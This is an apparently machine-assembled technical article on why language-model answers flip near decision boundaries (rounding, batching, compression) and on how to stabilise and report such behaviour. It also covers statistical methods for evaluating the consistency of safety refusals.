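- They examined the emergent abilities that earlier work had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of them appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.
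- They produced artificial jumps in image models. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens in an answer are not independent. They also state that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be illusions, but that their results do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

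One reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, at intermediate stages of training. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. Accuracy's threshold can't explain this, because the other two scores don't have one.

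Some jumps also appear while a single model is training. Barez and colleagues describe one in the in-context learning score, which measures how much a model gains from a longer context by comparing its error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. The score is continuous, yet it changes abruptly during a short period of training. In the same period, the model forms induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that came after it will come next.

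Averages can hide jumps as well as create them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites results in which the same model, trained from different random starting points, acquires a skill in some runs but not in others. As models grow, the share of successful runs can rise gradually, so the average changes smoothly even if no individual run has half the skill.

A continuous score can make a real jump without any part of the model changing abruptly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions mostly added up, and the sharp change came from their total, much as components A and B flipped an answer only together. Similarly, when small networks are trained on modular arithmetic, their accuracy on new problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply,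 but measurements of the internals show that the circuit responsible grows throughout the flat period.

By 2026, the dispute had narrowed. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model. Researchers looking for such changes now tend to accept the original criticism. For instance, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) avoids accuracy thresholds and still reports discontinuities in continuous internal measures.

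Researchers also use continuous scores to forecast model performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 sets of training data in which likelihood-based scores made results on five benchmarks "over 80% predictable" with 0.01% of the target compute. Predicting a smooth score is not always enough. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum gains nothing from nine correct digits, so the jump in exact-match success is real for them, and a forecast has to convert the smooth score into how often the whole answer will be correct.

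A model's skill can also jump without any change in its size or training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once users prompted models to work step by step. According to the report, researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and don't yet know whether newer prediction methods will help.

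## Can answers near the boundary be made stable?

An answer flips when a shift moves its margin past zero. An engineer can therefore reduce the shift, widen the margin, or replace the rule that turns scores into an answer. These changes take more computing time, lower accuracy or leave some questions unanswered.

### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

A kernel is a low-level GPU routine for one operation. A batch-invariant kernel groups the numbers in each sum the same way regardless of what else the server is processing, so rounding no longer depends on the server's load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

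For attention, SGLang fixes the block size, for example at 2,048 tokens, so a 6,000-token prompt always splits into blocks of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904. SGLang also had to change how it divides long prompts into chunks. The server processes up to 8,192 tokens per chunk, so after one 6,000-token prompt, the chunk has room for 2,192 tokens of the next. SGLang normally fills that space, which cuts the next prompt's second block after 144 tokens. In deterministic mode, it stops after the first block and leaves the second whole for the next chunk.

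In tests on Qwen3-8B, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode took 24% to 46% longer with the two faster attention routines, an average of 34%, while the original version from Thinking Machines took 61.5% longer. In September 2025, deterministic mode worked only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and on at most two GPUs. The *batch invariance* documentation for vLLM, another serving program, now lists some mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and describes a fixed order for combining results from several GPUs.

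With these kernels, a near-tie that used to depend on the server's load always resolves the same way. The kernels don't widen the margin, though, so a different number format or a compressed copy of the model can still flip the answer.

### Using more digits

Higher precision shrinks the rounding errors. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* compared single and batched runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in three formats, across 32,640 next-token choices.

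| Format | Standard deviation of the margin shift | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.084 | 320 |
| fp16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| fp32 | 0.000012 | 0 |

The noise in bf16 is eight times that in fp16 and causes about seven times as many flips, close to the eightfold increase that the density formula predicts. Using fp16 instead of bf16 can therefore avoid most of these flips without using more memory, provided the model's numbers fit fp16's narrower range.

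Running everything in fp32 roughly doubles the memory a model needs. Du and colleagues also measured 38% more delay. Even when run in fp32, copies of the same model stored in bf16 and fp16 produced identical texts for only 88% of school maths problems, because the two formats had rounded the weights differently.

### Recomputing only the close calls

Most steps have wide margins and don't need extra precision. Du and colleagues compute the logits in 16 bits as usual and redo only the last layer in fp32 when the margin is below 0.001, which happens at about 1% of steps. On an A10G GPU, agreement between TinyLlama's bf16 and fp16 texts rose from 41% to 63% on school maths and by 25 points on two sets of programming tasks. For Llama-3.2-3B the gain was 36 points. The method added less than 4% to the running time.

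Recomputing only the top two logits worked as well as recomputing the logits for the whole vocabulary. Recomputing the last layer at every step worked slightly worse, with 60% agreement on the maths problems, and took about 2.5 times as long. Du and colleagues explain that recomputing at every step also changes logits where the two formats already agreed, which can create new differences later in the text.

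The method repaired only 22 of the 59 maths texts that differed. The recomputation ran at the point of divergence in 30 texts, including those 22, and in the other 29 the margin was above the threshold. Du and colleagues found on another model that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked equally well. The bf16 grid would explain this, because every threshold in that range selects the same exact ties and misses pairs that are one step apart.

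The gain also depends on the model and the hardware. It was 8 to 10 points for two other models and zero for the Qwen models that are saturated in bf16. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 3 points on the A10G but 20 on another GPU. The gain disappeared with eight or more requests per batch. It was only 1 point when one copy of the model computed in an 8-bit format, because the hidden states reaching the last layer already differed too much for a more precise last layer to reconcile them.

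A higher threshold repairs more flips but requires more checks. *MarginGate*, a preprint by Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), uses a higher threshold to make batched bf16 runs match a deterministic reference. When the margin is below the threshold, a slower deterministic routine recomputes the step. If the routine picks a different token, the server outputs that token and replaces the stored internal state for that position. Earlier positions need no repair, because their stored states had not drifted further from the reference before the first flip.

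On Llama 3.1 8B, this method made every tested text match while checking 18.6% of steps. Only about 0.5% of steps flip on competition maths, so the method makes dozens of checks for each flip it prevents, but it adds less than half the delay of checking every step. A version of Qwen trained for reasoning needed checks at 49.5% of steps. In about a tenth of that model's flips, the reference token was outside the top 50 in the batched run, so these flips were not ordinary near-ties.

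Chu and colleagues choose the threshold by trying several values on sample problems and keeping the smallest that removes every difference. This doesn't guarantee stable answers on new text, which could contain a flip at a wider margin.

The same idea works for compressed models. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026), also a preprint, runs a small Qwen model with 4-bit weights and repeats a step with 8-bit weights when the model seems uncertain. On text written by the 8-bit version, the 4-bit version would have picked a different token at 3.8% of steps. Repeating the 15% of steps with the smallest margins caught 94% of these flips. Choosing steps by entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all tokens, caught 78%. Margin does better here because a flip needs only the top two tokens to be close, however little probability the other tokens hold.

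Catching 94% of flips still leaves about one for every two answers, because answers averaged 245 tokens. In live runs on 150 school maths problems, accuracy was 64.0% with 8 bits, 55.3% with 4 bits and 62.7% with an entropy threshold that repeated 16% of steps. The sample was too small to distinguish the threshold's result from either of the others. Khan and colleagues simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, so they could estimate the savings in memory reads but not the speed.

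### Training for wider margins

Training can reduce the number of close calls before the model is in use. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* adds a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the margin is smaller than a target m:

loss = prediction error + max(0, m − margin)

The margin here is the lead of the model's top token over the second-ranked token, whether or not the top token is correct. An earlier version rewarded the correct token's lead instead. When the correct token ranked third or seventh, that reward pushed it up towards the top token and created new near-ties.

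The preprint sets m to 2Q, where Q is a value larger than 99.9% of the measured shifts. The factor of two comes from the bound for shifts in single logits, but Q already measures the shift in the margin, so a margin of Q would be enough. In practice, 2Q gave the best trade-off in four of the six models tested, and two models did not benefit at that setting.

The main experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on school maths, with and without the penalty.

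| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Token flips in about 30,000 steps | 197 | 128 |
| Texts that changed with batch size | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Median margin at a flip | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The penalty removed 35% of the flips and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. With a quarter of the target margin, it removed only 10% of the flips and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The remaining flips occurred at the same margins as before, because training does not change the size of the rounding errors. Training with the penalty on maths problems did not make a model more stable on programming tasks.

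### Is a wider margin earned?

Scaling up every logit widens the margins but also scales up the noise. Du and colleagues found that this kind of sharpening had no effect on agreement.

A penalty that widens margins relative to the noise can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with a margin of 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 60%, and is right on 60% of them. If training raises the margin to 1.5, the probability becomes 82%. The wider margin is justified if the model is now right about 82% of the time. If it is still right on only 60%, its answers flip less often, but its confidence is 22 points too high.

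Perplexity helps distinguish the two cases, because it rises when a model puts too much probability on the wrong tokens. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text reduced flips by 22% and lowered perplexity by 26%, so the model's extra confidence on that kind of text was largely justified. Adding the margin penalty then raised perplexity by 2.2% at the recommended target and by 39.5% at four times that target. Together with the lower accuracy on maths, this suggests that some of the stability from the penalty came from unjustified confidence.

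### Averaging several readings

An evaluator can also average several measurements of the margin. If their errors are independent, averaging k measurements divides the noise by √k. In the hypothetical test with margins of standard deviation 4 and noise of 0.1, averaging 16 measurements reduces the noise to 0.025 and the flip rate from 0.8% to 0.2%, but takes 16 times as much computation.

Averaging readings does not remove the errors they share. If each pair of readings has a correlation of 0.5, averaging never reduces the noise below 71% of its original size. Repeating a prompt on a perfectly repeatable server does not help, because every reading has the same error. For the same reason, repetition does not remove the rounding error in a compressed model's weights.

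Averaging over different wordings or option orders reduces only the errors that vary between them. In Huang's yes/no experiments, averaging over the two printed orders would cancel Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias towards the last option but keep its larger bias towards the word "no". Correcting the bias that remains requires estimating it, for example with contextual calibration.

An evaluator who can see only the text of an answer can sample the model repeatedly and take a majority vote, but this works poorly near a tie. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6, two single samples disagree 48% of the time, and two majority votes of 25 samples each disagree 26% of the time. At a probability of 0.51, the majority votes still disagree almost half the time.

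### Returning more than one label

All these methods still choose the label with the highest score, a rule called the argmax. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) replaces it with a rule that can return several labels when the scores are close.

The rule starts from ε, the size of the shift that it should tolerate, measured as the straight-line distance between two lists of scores. For each label j, let R_j be the set of score lists in which j has a clear lead:

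R_j = all w with w_j ≥ w_i + ε/√2 for every other label i

The inflated argmax of a score list w returns every label whose clear-lead region is nearby:

all j for which the distance from w to R_j is less than ε

With two labels, this method returns both when their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2. If ε is 0.05, it returns both when the higher probability is below about 51.8%.

The stability theorem states that if two score lists v and w are less than ε apart, the sets of labels returned for them share at least one label. A shift smaller than ε can therefore change "yes" to "yes or no", but never to "no" alone.

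The ordinary argmax cannot have this guarantee for any ε, however small. Two score lists on opposite sides of a tie can be arbitrarily close together, yet the argmax returns "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Every rule that always returns exactly one label has the same problem, unless it returns the same label for every score list. If the scores move gradually from a clear "yes" to a clear "no", the answer must jump somewhere along the way.

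A simpler rule, which returns every label within ε/√2 of the top score, has the same guarantee as the inflated argmax and returns a single label in exactly the same cases. The inflated argmax can return smaller sets when several labels have scores near the top. For example, when ε is 0.05 and two labels tie for the top score, it includes a third only if that label's score is within 0.026 of theirs, compared with 0.035 for the simpler rule. Soloff and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee can return a single label more often than these two, as long as it always includes the top label and treats all labels alike.

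They designed the method for a different disturbance, the removal of one example from the training data. To keep the scores stable, they average the predictions of many models, each trained on a random half of the data. With n training examples and L labels, the share of examples whose removal could produce a set with no label in common is at most

(1 / ε²) × (1 − 1/L) / (n − 1)

For 60,000 images of clothing in ten classes and ε at 0.05, the limit is 0.6%. This limit applies to an average over every possible half of the data, but the experiment averaged only 200 models, and its figure for the least stable test image was about 14%. The method returned an average of 1.018 labels per image. It returned only the correct label for 88.6% of images, compared with 87.9% for a single model.

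The overlap theorem holds for any two lists of scores, whatever caused the difference, so using it on a large language model doesn't require training 200 copies, which would be far too expensive. An evaluator could apply the rule to an existing model's option probabilities and choose ε to exceed the shifts that rounding or compression causes.

### Leaving close calls undecided

When there are only two labels, returning both amounts to abstaining. An abstention rule withholds the answer whenever the margin is below a chosen width. For the hypothetical test of 10,000 yes/no questions, which has about 80 flips without abstention, the results are:

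| Answers withheld | Share of questions | Share of flips removed | Flips left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin below 0.1 | 2% | 79% | 17 |
| Margin below 0.2 | 4% | 98% | 2 |
| Margin below 0.3 | 6% | 99.9% | Fewer than 1 |

A width of twice the noise therefore removes nearly all the flips. It also withholds about 320 answers that would not have flipped.

The cutoff for withholding answers has to match the size of the disturbance. If the noise is 1 logit instead of 0.1, withholding answers with margins below 0.2 logits removes only about a quarter of the flips. Removing 98% would require a cutoff of 2 logits, which withholds 38% of the test answers. Abstention is therefore practical against rounding, but it withholds too many answers when the disturbance comes from irrelevant text or a poor compression method. It also fails when a model reasons its way to opposite conclusions after an early near-tie,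 because the final margin can be wide in both runs.

A more basic objection is that an abstention band replaces one boundary with two. If the band extends 0.2 on either side of zero, questions with signed margins near +0.2 switch between "yes" and "undecided", and those near −0.2 switch between "no" and "undecided". Margins are about as dense at these points as at zero, so noise of 0.1 changes the outcome of about 80 questions at each edge, or about 160 in total, twice as many as without the band.

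The band does make each change less severe. An answer can go directly from "yes" to "no" only if its margin crosses the whole band, which takes a shift of at least 0.4, or four standard deviations of the noise. The expected number of such reversals in 10,000 questions is about 0.001.

The benefit depends on what happens to undecided cases. If a person reviews them, a flip at the edge of the undecided range mostly affects the reviewer's workload. If a moderation system blocks every undecided message, it has only moved its boundary by 0.2 logits, and messages near the new boundary will flip between allowed and blocked about as often as messages near the old one did.

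### Keeping the earlier answer

A classifier can avoid flipping back and forth by keeping its existing answer until the new margin clearly favours another one. This is called hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching on and off constantly. A thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leave it as it is in between. For a classifier with a width of 0.2, an existing "yes" changes to "no" only when the signed margin falls below −0.2, and changes back only when it rises above +0.2.

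If a question has a signed margin of +0.05 and each run adds independent noise of 0.1, greedy decoding answers "no" in 31% of runs, and two consecutive runs disagree 43% of the time. With hysteresis, an existing "yes" changes in 0.6% of runs and an existing "no" in 6.7%. Over a long series, consecutive answers disagree about 1% of the time, and every run still produces a "yes" or a "no".

This is consistent with the argument that a single-label rule must jump, because the output no longer depends on the scores alone. At a signed margin of +0.05, the answer can be either "yes" or "no", depending on the previous one. The system must therefore store its earlier answer and detect when a question is repeated. A new question has no earlier answer to keep, and a reworded question counts as new unless the software can match it to the original.

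Hysteresis can also preserve an answer that was produced by noise. In the example, the first answer is "no" 31% of the time, although the margin without noise favours "yes", and that "no" then lasts for 15 runs on average. Two servers that start with different answers can keep disagreeing even when they compute identical scores. Hysteresis also delays real corrections. If an improved model moves the margin from +0.1 to −0.1, the old "yes" will usually remain for several runs, and without noise it would never change.

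## What should an evaluation of classifier-like behaviour report?

Even if an operator makes near-tied answers repeatable, an evaluator still has to describe how the model behaves. A common safety test gives a chat model a set of harmful requests, labels each reply as a refusal or compliance, and reports the share of refusals. The test treats the model as a classifier with two outputs, even though the model writes free text.

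Suppose two models each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests in a single run. Model A always refuses the same 95 and always answers the other five, while Model B refuses each request with probability 0.95. If users send each request 20 times, Model A still answers only five of the requests, but Model B answers about 64 of them at least once.

### How often refusals change

In a preprint, *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose replies did not all receive the same label.

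| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

One deviating reply is enough to count, so these rates rise with the number of runs and are not comparable to a flip rate between two runs.

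Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so the changes at temperature 0 have other causes. Qwen 2.5's five replies were identical for only 17.6% of requests, which is consistent with batching and rounding effects. The judge also caused some changes because it ran at its default temperature. It gave identical replies different labels for 9 of Qwen 2.5's requests, so at least 9 of that model's 81 changes came from the judge alone.

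Much of the variation involved partial help. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way scheme. The share fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

Human review can remove even more apparent flips. In a workshop paper, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) changed how many requests a server processed together. Automatic scoring flagged 0.51% of safety labels as changed. One reviewer then read 63 suspected flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implied a rate of about 0.16% across the full set. Many of the others were refusals in different words.

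When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected flips on one machine, 22 labels changed with the serving program's standard routines and none changed with its batch-invariant routines. A refusal test should therefore use the same serving setup as the deployed model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports surprising variance in a safety benchmark after trivial changes to the procedure.

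Instability was greatest where the right answer is debatable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By this measure, 89% of 112 copyright requests to Llama were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

For Llama, a single reply matched the majority of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single reply is one of the five. A majority label can also hide rare compliance. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, but after three refusals in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of compliance is still 63%. After 100 refusals in a row, it is 3%.

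Larsen estimates that an attacker needs a median of two attempts to get a harmful answer, but this covers only the 454 of 3,504 model-request combinations in which the model complied at least once. A median of two also means that in about half of these combinations the model complied in at least half of the runs, so many were not requests it usually refused.

The definition of a failure can matter as much as the sampling. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, another preprint, sent each of 90 risky prompts to several models 100 times at temperature 0. Two of them compare as follows:

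| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma fails four times as often under the first definition, eleven times as often under the second and two and a half times as often under the third.

### Recording scores instead of verdicts

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests, so the test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In a hypothetical test, a system assigns refusal probabilities of 0.97, 0.80, 0.52 and 0.42 to four harmful requests, and 0.60, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.03 to four harmless ones. It refuses a request when the probability exceeds a threshold.

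| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

A ROC curve plots the two columns against each other at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here the harmful request scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the area is 0.81. The area would be 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

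The area depends only on the ranking. Squaring every probability in the example would leave it at 0.81, but at a threshold of 0.5 the system would then refuse two harmful requests instead of three. An evaluator therefore also needs a measure of whether the probabilities are accurate. One such measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. The example scores 0.15, which rises to 0.19 after squaring the probabilities.

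This score makes sense for a guard model whose output estimates the probability that a message is unsafe. A chat model's refusal frequency does not necessarily estimate that probability. If a model refuses a mildly risky request 60% of the time, the request does not therefore have an estimated 60% chance of being harmful. The frequency is still worth recording because it describes what users will experience.

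An evaluator can report how many verdicts fall close to the threshold in use, within a range that matches the score shifts expected in deployment. Neither the area nor the Brier score shows this count. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 changes two of the eight labels, one harmful and one harmless.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose that answering a harmful request costs C_miss, refusing a harmless one costs C_false, and p is an accurate probability that the request is harmful. Answering has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Refusing is cheaper when

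p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The best threshold is 0.5 only when both errors are equally bad. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold falls to 0.1. In the example, a model with a threshold of 0.1 refuses all four harmful requests and two harmless ones, for a total loss of 2, counting each needless refusal as 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers one harmful request and refuses one harmless one, for a total loss of 10.

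The formula needs probabilities that are accurate for the requests the system will receive. Half of the requests in the example are harmful, but in real traffic the share might be one in 1,000. With the same error rates, a threshold of 0.1 would then refuse about 500 harmless requests in every 1,000. A threshold of 0.65 would refuse no harmless requests and miss half of the harmful ones, for an average loss of 4.5 per 1,000 requests. An operator can adjust the probabilities to reflect the lower share of harmful requests, or choose the threshold with the lowest total loss on a representative sample.

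### Comparing two conditions

To find out whether a change such as compression affects refusals, an evaluator should send the same requests under both conditions and keep the pairs together. A test of 500 requests might give:

| | Refused after | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before | 400 | 30 |
| Answered before | 20 | 50 |

The number of refusals falls from 430 to 420, or from 86% to 84%. McNemar's test uses only the requests whose label changed. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, its statistic is

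(b − c)² / (b + c)

which here is 10² / 50 = 2. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this result is not significant. With few changes, an exact version treats each one as a coin toss. Here it gives a p-value of 0.20, the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither direction is favoured.

The test checks only whether the changes are balanced, so many answers can flip without a significant result. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy as the original on 25,282 test items (p = 0.60), yet 8.71% of the items changed between right and wrong. A different 8-bit setup changed 9.03% of the items, but its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, which the test detected easily.

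Kübler and colleagues reject the flip rate as a sign of damage, noting that simply rerunning the original model changed 1.31% of the results. The direction of the changes does matter more for judging whether accuracy fell. But a refusal evaluation may also ask whether the model still treats each request the same way, and that requires the flip rate and its noise floor. Their test is one-sided because they look only for losses. A refusal test should usually look in both directions, since extra refusals of harmless requests are also errors.

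A non-significant result can also mean that the test was too small. Under Zhuang and colleagues' planning rule, a test with 500 items and 10% disagreement can reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more. In the example, the 95% interval for the change in the refusal rate runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 0.8 points. An evaluator who wants to claim that the rate is unchanged should decide beforehand how large a change is tolerable, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit.

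Kadadekar's results show that an overall null result can leave out how many replies changed and in which direction. One experiment varied which other requests shared a batch and found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only a change of at least 4.7 points. Of the 31 replies that changed between safe and unsafe, 28 became unsafe. If the changes were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 200,000 tries, but they may not be independent, because the same prompt could change under several conditions. In another experiment, across 15 models, more replies changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81), so the direction seems to depend on the models and setup.

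An evaluator can save effort by concentrating on questions whose results change easily. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and removed the exam questions whose result never changed. This nearly halved the test and kept 86% of the flips that 4-bit compression caused. The flip rate was 31% on the remaining questions and 21% on the full test, so a rate measured on a filtered test is not an estimate of the rate on the full one.

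### When the API returns only text

If an API returns only text, the evaluator has to estimate each probability by sampling. With n independent samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), which for a probability near one half is 5 points with 100 samples and 0.5 points with 10,000. To distinguish p₁ from p₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs about

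n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Probabilities to distinguish | Samples per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 380 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 2,300 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 9,800 |

In Broadwater's experiments, writing and judging one reply took about 1,800 tokens. Distinguishing a probability of 0.49 from one of 0.51 on a single request would therefore take about 35 million tokens across both conditions.

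That precision is worth the extra samples when one fixed prompt runs at very high volume and each outcome matters. Over a million uses, a difference of two points is 20,000 replies. For most test sets, it is better to add requests than to repeat each one more often. If 5% of requests always fail and the rest never do, a test of 90 requests has a standard error of 2.3 points, however often the evaluator repeats them. Broadwater found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This may be enough for an average over many prompts, but for one prompt with a 5% failure rate, 50 samples give a standard error of 3 points.

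If the deployed system decodes greedily, the difference matters on every use, but sampling at temperature 1 is an inefficient way to detect it. If the answer is a single token and the API allows it, the evaluator can lower the temperature to 0.1. This widens the gap to about 0.60 against 0.40, so about 100 samples per condition are enough to detect it.

All these calculations assume independent samples, so they do not apply to greedy decoding on a perfectly repeatable server. Broadwater also notes that shared conditions on a server can make replies correlated, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

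### When probabilities mislead

When an API returns token probabilities, reading those for the first token takes far less computation than sampling, but it may not reveal whether the model refuses, because "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I can explain". Wang and colleagues read Llama 2 7B Chat's written answers and found that it refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject. Scoring by first token can still assign an option to each of those questions.

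The wording of the prompt can also distort the first token. When Wang and colleagues included a format example whose answer was "C", the answer read from Llama 2 70B's first token was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first token already matched its text.

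In newer models, a very high probability on the first token of a reply can be a poor guide to how the reply ends. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school maths problems. Forcing the model to start with less likely tokens hardly changed how often it reached the right answer.

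*The First Token Knows* (2026) skips spaces, punctuation and phrases such as "Answer:" and measures confidence at the first token that carries content. It divides the entropy of the K most likely tokens by the largest value that entropy could have, then subtracts the result from 1 to get the score. Like other entropy measures, this score can be high even when the margin is small. With K = 10, an exact tie between two tokens that hold all the probability still scores 0.70. For refusals, the evaluator should check on a sample of written replies that the chosen token predicts the outcome.

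High confidence doesn't guarantee a stable classifier. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity detectors on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update but left the detectors unchanged. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the detectors made 72% of their errors with confidence above 0.8.

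Sahoo and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 numbers. This noise has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6 times the embedding's length, and rotates the embedding by roughly 31 degrees, but they describe it as about 2% of the embedding's length, or one degree of rotation. They also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed shift to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because such a shift changes all of a linear detector's scores by nearly the same amount, so their ranking and the ROC area should hardly change.

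The experiment shows that a detector can remain confident after its inputs have changed too much for it to work. Monitoring average confidence would miss this failure, so an operator needs to test the detector on labelled examples after every model update. The experiment didn't test a real update, and it doesn't show that small updates break detectors.

### A reporting list

A report on a refusal test, or on any similar yes/no behaviour, should include:

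- the model version, number format, serving software, batch settings and temperature, and the number of runs per request
- the definition of each label, how often the judge disagrees with itself on identical replies, and how many flips a person checked
- the estimated probability of each outcome for every request, with its uncertainty and whether it comes from sampling or token probabilities
- the ROC curve and its area, plus the Brier score where the probabilities are meant as forecasts
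- the threshold, the costs behind it, the share of undecided answers if the system can abstain, and how many labels change when the threshold moves by a stated amount
- for a comparison, all four cells of the paired table, the interval for the difference, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, and the flip rate next to its noise floor
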